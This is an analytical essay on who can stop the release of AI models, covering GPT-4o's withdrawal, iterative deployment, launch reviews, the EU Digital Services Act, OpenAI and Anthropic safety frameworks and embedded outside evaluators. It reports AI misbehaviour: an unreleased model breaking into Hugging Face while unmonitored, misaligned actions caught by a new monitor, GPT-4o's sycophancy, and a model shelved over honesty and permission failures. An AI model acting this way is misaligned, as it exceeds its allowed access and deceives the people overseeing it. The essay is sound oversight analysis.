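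*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, so the objections were not only sentimental. One person who used it in a creative business called the sudden loss a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts that used the campaign's hashtag, so the percentages describe the protesters, not ChatGPT users in general.

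The dispute continued after GPT-4o returned. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Users later complained that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model they had chosen. A company might see this as a narrower alternative to withdrawal, because it replaces the model only where the risk seems highest. But a sudden change of tone may also upset people most in those conversations.

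In January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that users had needed more time to move their work and had liked the model's warmth, and that newer models now offered more control over tone. Each day, 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of that number would be 500,000 people.

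OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 was much easier because it removed a version that people had used for only a few days. By August, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's count. People build habits and ways of working around a model, so withdrawing it becomes more disruptive the longer they have used it. Slow harms, such as growing dependence, therefore tend to become visible when withdrawal is hardest.

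Keeping the old model available makes the change easier, but it also prolongs any harm the model causes. GPT-4o stayed available for another six months, and Silberling reported that it was still the OpenAI model with the highest sycophancy score. Two weeks' notice might be reasonable for retiring a popular model, but it is too long if the model is putting people in danger.

### The argument over gradual release

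OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a person at most mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. It initially withheld its early model GPT-2 because of concerns about malicious use. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Releasing models gradually, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, shows the company how people use and misuse them and gives society time to adapt.

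OpenAI's 2026 account of long-running models gives some evidence for this view. During limited internal use of a new model, OpenAI found failures that its evaluations had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that checks a whole task instead of each action separately. When OpenAI reran a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

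In this case, real use revealed what tests had missed. However, the users were OpenAI's own staff under close monitoring, so the case supports a small, supervised trial more than a public release. Even that trial was not fully contained, since the published training result came from the same model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by a MIRI author, argues that if an experiment would probably kill everyone, "we aren't obliged by scientific honor to run the experiment anyway". OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help align still more capable systems. The reply objects that nobody knows whether a system could help in this way before it could cause a catastrophe. Steady progress would not remove that danger, because a predictable change can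 still be very fast.

OpenAI partly allows for this. In its 2025 statement, it accepts that a future model's risks may outweigh its benefits, in which case it might test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only what the model has produced. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused two weeks of training, was keeping its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold, and was adding safeguards earlier in development. OpenAI has since said that it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. These steps address MIRI's objection more directly than a careful ramp does, because the danger MIRI fears could arise before any public release.

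Critics also disagree with OpenAI about the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thinks the 2025 statement tips the company towards release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). For rare harms, the burden of proof may decide whether a model is released. If a severe failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a test of 100,000 has a 99% chance of finding none. After such a result, a company would probably release the model if it required proof of danger, but not if it required proof of safety.

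The case for gradual release is strongest if models that could cause a catastrophe would first cause smaller, noticeable failures. Many engineering faults give such warnings, and OpenAI's internal trial fits that pattern. MIRI's objection has the most force if a model could become capable of irreversible harm before anyone had seen a serious failure. Past releases can't settle which is true, because developers have survived every failure they have learned from so far.

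## Who can stop a release

The sixth premise of the argument from precedent is that a bad result stops the release. This requires evidence that the right people can see, a rule for how bad a result must be to stop the release, and someone with the authority to stop it. A company with only two of these can still release a bad candidate, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Its testers were uneasy and its managers had the authority to wait, but it had no rule for weighing that unease against a good A/B test.

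### How commercial launches are decided

Companies that run many experiments write down their launch criteria before the results arrive, as Spotify did with its four conditions. Otherwise, a team could choose its measure of success after seeing the results. If a team tests a useless change on ten unrelated metrics, the chance that at least one shows a significant improvement is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

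Even with a fixed metric, the team that built a candidate is a poor judge of it. Engineers tend to look for bugs only when a result disappoints them, so the mistakes they miss mostly favour launching. A launch review brings in people who did not build the candidate. In a 2011 video about its search engine, Google described having a separate analyst write up the test results for a meeting of senior engineers, who then decided whether to launch.

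A company can also stop releases by a fixed rule instead of leaving the decision to a person. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* describes a conflict between developers and the engineers who keep a service running. Developers want to launch new features, while the engineers would prefer fewer changes because changes cause most outages. The two sides agree in advance on an "error budget". If a service handles a billion requests a quarter and its target is 99.9% success, a million requests may fail. A release that breaks 400,000 of them uses up 40% of the budget. When the budget runs out, launches stop until the service is reliable again. A monitoring system counts the failures, so neither side can argue about the number.

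LinkedIn divided authority similarly in its ramping algorithm, letting the people responsible for each metric set its risk limit. These arrangements work well when everyone agrees on what to count, but they help less when the harm is a change in users' mood or trust in the product, which may not count toward any limit.

### Experiments on people

Hospitals and universities have ethics boards that can stop a study before it starts. Companies mostly ran A/B tests without anything similar until a Facebook study caused an outcry in 2014.

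For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users. Some people saw fewer positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, then counted the emotional words in what these users wrote. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by about 0.1 percentage points. The effect was tiny but statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that emotions can spread through a social network without people meeting.

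Critics objected that Facebook had tried to change people's feelings without asking them. For consent, the researchers relied on the terms users accept when they join, and nobody could opt out. Cornell University's ethics board had not reviewed the experiment because Facebook had run it and Cornell's researchers only worked with the results. The journal that published the study added an expression of concern about consent. It also noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules for research on human subjects.

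The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended such experiments, arguing that Facebook already decided which posts people saw, and nobody knew whether its usual choices made them happier or sadder. A company that changes the feed for everyone without a test, she argued, exposes more people and learns less. Meyer and colleagues later found, in studies published in 2019, that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. But Robert Mislavsky and colleagues found that people disliked corporate experiments no more than they disliked the worst version being tested.

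Meyer's argument is strongest when the company would otherwise release the candidate untested. It is weaker when the company creates a worse experience only to study it, as Facebook did with a gloomier feed it had no plans to launch. An AI developer's test of a warmer chatbot is closer to the first case, but if the developer already suspects that the warmer version will make some users dependent, it should have to justify the test as well as the launch.

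In October 2014, Facebook announced stricter review for research on particular groups of people or on deeply personal subjects, such as emotions. It set up a panel of senior researchers, engineers, lawyers and privacy staff. The panel could examine a proposal before the experiment ran, which gave it a chance to prevent harm. But all its members worked for Facebook, and the public did not see the proposals.

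### The Digital Services Act and TikTok Lite

The European Union went further with its Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these platforms must assess the risks of their services, including their recommenders, every year and before deploying functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The risks include harm to minors and to mental well-being.

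In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave adults points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The European Commission suspected that TikTok had launched the rewards without properly assessing whether they would make the app more addictive, especially for children who got past the age check.

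| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 17 | The Commission gives TikTok 24 hours to supply its risk assessment |
| April 22 | The Commission opens a formal case and threatens to suspend the rewards |
| April 24 | TikTok suspends them itself |
| August 5 | TikTok's promise to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently becomes legally binding, and the Commission closes the case |

The Commission never ruled on whether TikTok had broken the law, and it imposed no fine. TikTok also promised not to launch another programme that would get around the commitment, and breaking that promise would itself be an offence.

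This is the nearest legal precedent for a release gate on a recommender. The law does not require approval before a launch, and the platform is the first to judge whether a function is risky enough to need an assessment. But a regulator demanded the evidence and got the function switched off within a week. That was useful because any addiction would have developed slowly, but it would have been much less useful against a harm that happens on the first day and can't be undone.

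Enforcement on the main apps has been slower. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommender broke the Act by encouraging compulsive use. The first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, concerned its verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data.

### The release rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

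OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated substantially in April 2025, contains the company's main voluntary rules for severe risks. It defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

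The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. It then advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, and the leadership can reject the advice. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process and can halt a release under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025. The committee does not report to the team behind the model, but the company supplies most of the committee's evidence.

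Much depends on what "sufficiently" means, and the standard can change. Fortune (2025) reported that the update would let OpenAI consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, provided OpenAI announced the change publicly and judged that its own release did not meaningfully add to the danger. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model achieves less when people can get a similar one elsewhere. But if every company adopts the same exception, one careless release loosens the rule for all of them.

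Anthropic rewrote its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. It had earlier promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. The new policy drops that unconditional promise, partly because a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and commits to considering a delay if it is ahead of its competitors and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. Outsiders therefore have more evidence than before, but a weaker rule to hold the company to. The chief executive and a designated officer make the main decisions, and the board is informed.

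Both companies have also found that a check at public release comes too late to prevent some harms. In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* by Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated its abilities. The rule for when to monitor thus depended on predicting a model's abilities correctly. OpenAI now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning on its more capable models. The new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

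A month after the breach became public, OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical, the first time it had applied the highest level of its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response to the rating, then released Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It describes full safety cases, like those for aircraft or nuclear plants, as a goal.

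Anthropic has added its own internal gate. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research and would delay its next large training run until at least January 2027.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI stopped the launch because its own researchers raised concerns about honesty and permission. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision to Zeff.

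In this case, all three parts of the gate worked. Tests measured the problem, the company had a standard for those tests, and somebody enforced it even though the new model did its job better than its predecessor. The decision required a sacrifice from the company, unlike OpenAI's 2025 promise to let behaviour problems block a launch.

It is less clear how much OpenAI gave up. It said it would concentrate on later models, which it expected to be more capable, so it was losing one version in a quick series. The decision also followed a summer of reports about AI agents getting out of control, when a bad launch would have been unusually embarrassing. A company might decide differently if it had no other model to compete with a rival's, or if fewer people were paying attention.

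Outsiders can't repeat the judgement. They know which two areas got worse and that, by Jain's description, the model fell short of "the bar", but they don't know where the bar was. If OpenAI lowered it slightly for the next model, the public would probably not find out.

### Outside assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI.

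Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. Six METR staff use Anthropic's offices and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require redactions. It argues that it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

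The first large report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected.

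The access still revealed doubt that a reader of Anthropic's public documents could not have known about. In August, Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under 2 and an acknowledgment that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it left out most of the doubt, which anyone deciding whether a limit of 2 had been crossed would have wanted to know about.

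Critics doubt that this amounts to oversight. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that some of METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. A bank examiner, by contrast, works for a regulator with legal powers, so the bank can't dismiss the examiner over a critical report. Gyges is right about authority, but METR's report shows that an evaluator can be useful without it, provided it can publish statements the company would have worded differently.

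OpenAI's programme started in November with four organisations, and the terms are tighter.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; can publish what staff tell them only if OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The assessment is limited to that run in its first phase |
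| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not "employee-like". Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. This may be the most useful term in the agreement, because it gives an outsider's unredacted evidence to people who can stop a release.

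Apollo has been less satisfied. EconoTimes reported that by early December its head of research was complaining that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to staff. Employees often know about problems that no document mentions. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this kind of work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

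In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised. That seems fair, though the assessors are at least looking at the right stage. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model just before launch could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

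### State and federal rules

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't require any official to approve a release.

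OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the company's legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework remains voluntary and may go beyond the law. The two can define catastrophic risk differently. A state may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor, which brought the law closer to California's. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

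The federal government has shown more power, though it has less law to rely on. In June 2026, an executive order set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

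So an outsider has already quickly blocked frontier models. But such decisions are hard to evaluate because the administration has refused to release information about its testing framework. Developers can't prepare for criteria they haven't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

| Gate | Who sees the evidence | Who can block |
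|---|---|---|
| Commercial launch review | The team and internal reviewers | Managers, or software that applies agreed limits |
| Facebook's research panel | Facebook staff | The panel and Facebook's managers |
| Digital Services Act | The platform, and the Commission on request | The Commission, usually after launch |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI's safety group, leadership and board committee | Leadership or the board committee |
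| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic's leadership and board, with a shorter public version | Anthropic's leadership |
| Embedded assessors | The assessors, within agreed limits | Nobody among them |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The public sees frameworks and reports; the states get incident reports | No state official before release |
| US pre-release access | Government testers | In practice, the federal government |

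### Checking a decision based on private logs

Much of the evidence for releasing a frontier model comes from conversations and internal tasks that the developer can't simply publish. Public conversation datasets such as WildChat differ too much from current use to replace them.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, thinks people are talking about audits before the science can support them. Accountants can audit a company because they agree on how to measure profit. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. Until standards exist, she wants companies to publish the evidence itself so that many people can debate what it means.

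METR's experience supports her. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's researchers were uncertain how to put it together. When evidence is that ambiguous, six careful readers may reach a different conclusion than sixty would. Anthropic's concern about helping rivals go faster is still serious, particularly to anyone who wants AI development to slow down.

If developers published forecasts, as OpenAI has already tried, outsiders could check them without seeing the logs. Before a release, the developer would publish the rate it expects for each kind of misbehaviour, a range that should contain the real rate nine times out of ten, and the rate at which it would hold the model back. A few weeks after release, it would publish the real rates. If it made 20 forecasts, about two of the real rates should fall outside their ranges. Six or more would do so only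 about 1% of the time if each range really had a 90% chance of containing the real rate and the errors were independent. Errors in one release often share a cause, so several releases would give a fairer test.

The published threshold would matter as much as the score, because everyone would know if the developer launched a model whose forecast for deception was above the threshold, or raised the threshold between models.

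The developer would still be evaluating its own model, since it would choose the grader and count the flags. An embedded assessor could help by holding a copy of the forecasts before release and regrading a sample of real conversations. A purely random sample would have to be very large. Reading 3,000 unflagged replies without finding a missed case shows only that missed cases probably make up fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged replies, while several of the behaviours OpenAI tracks occur less than once in 5,000 replies. Assessors would do better to read the replies that a second, more sensitive grader flags, along with a smaller random sample.

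This record would cover only the candidates that reached users, as a shop's record of its offline checks does. Because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it will never have real rates from public use, so nobody can find out whether that decision prevented much harm.
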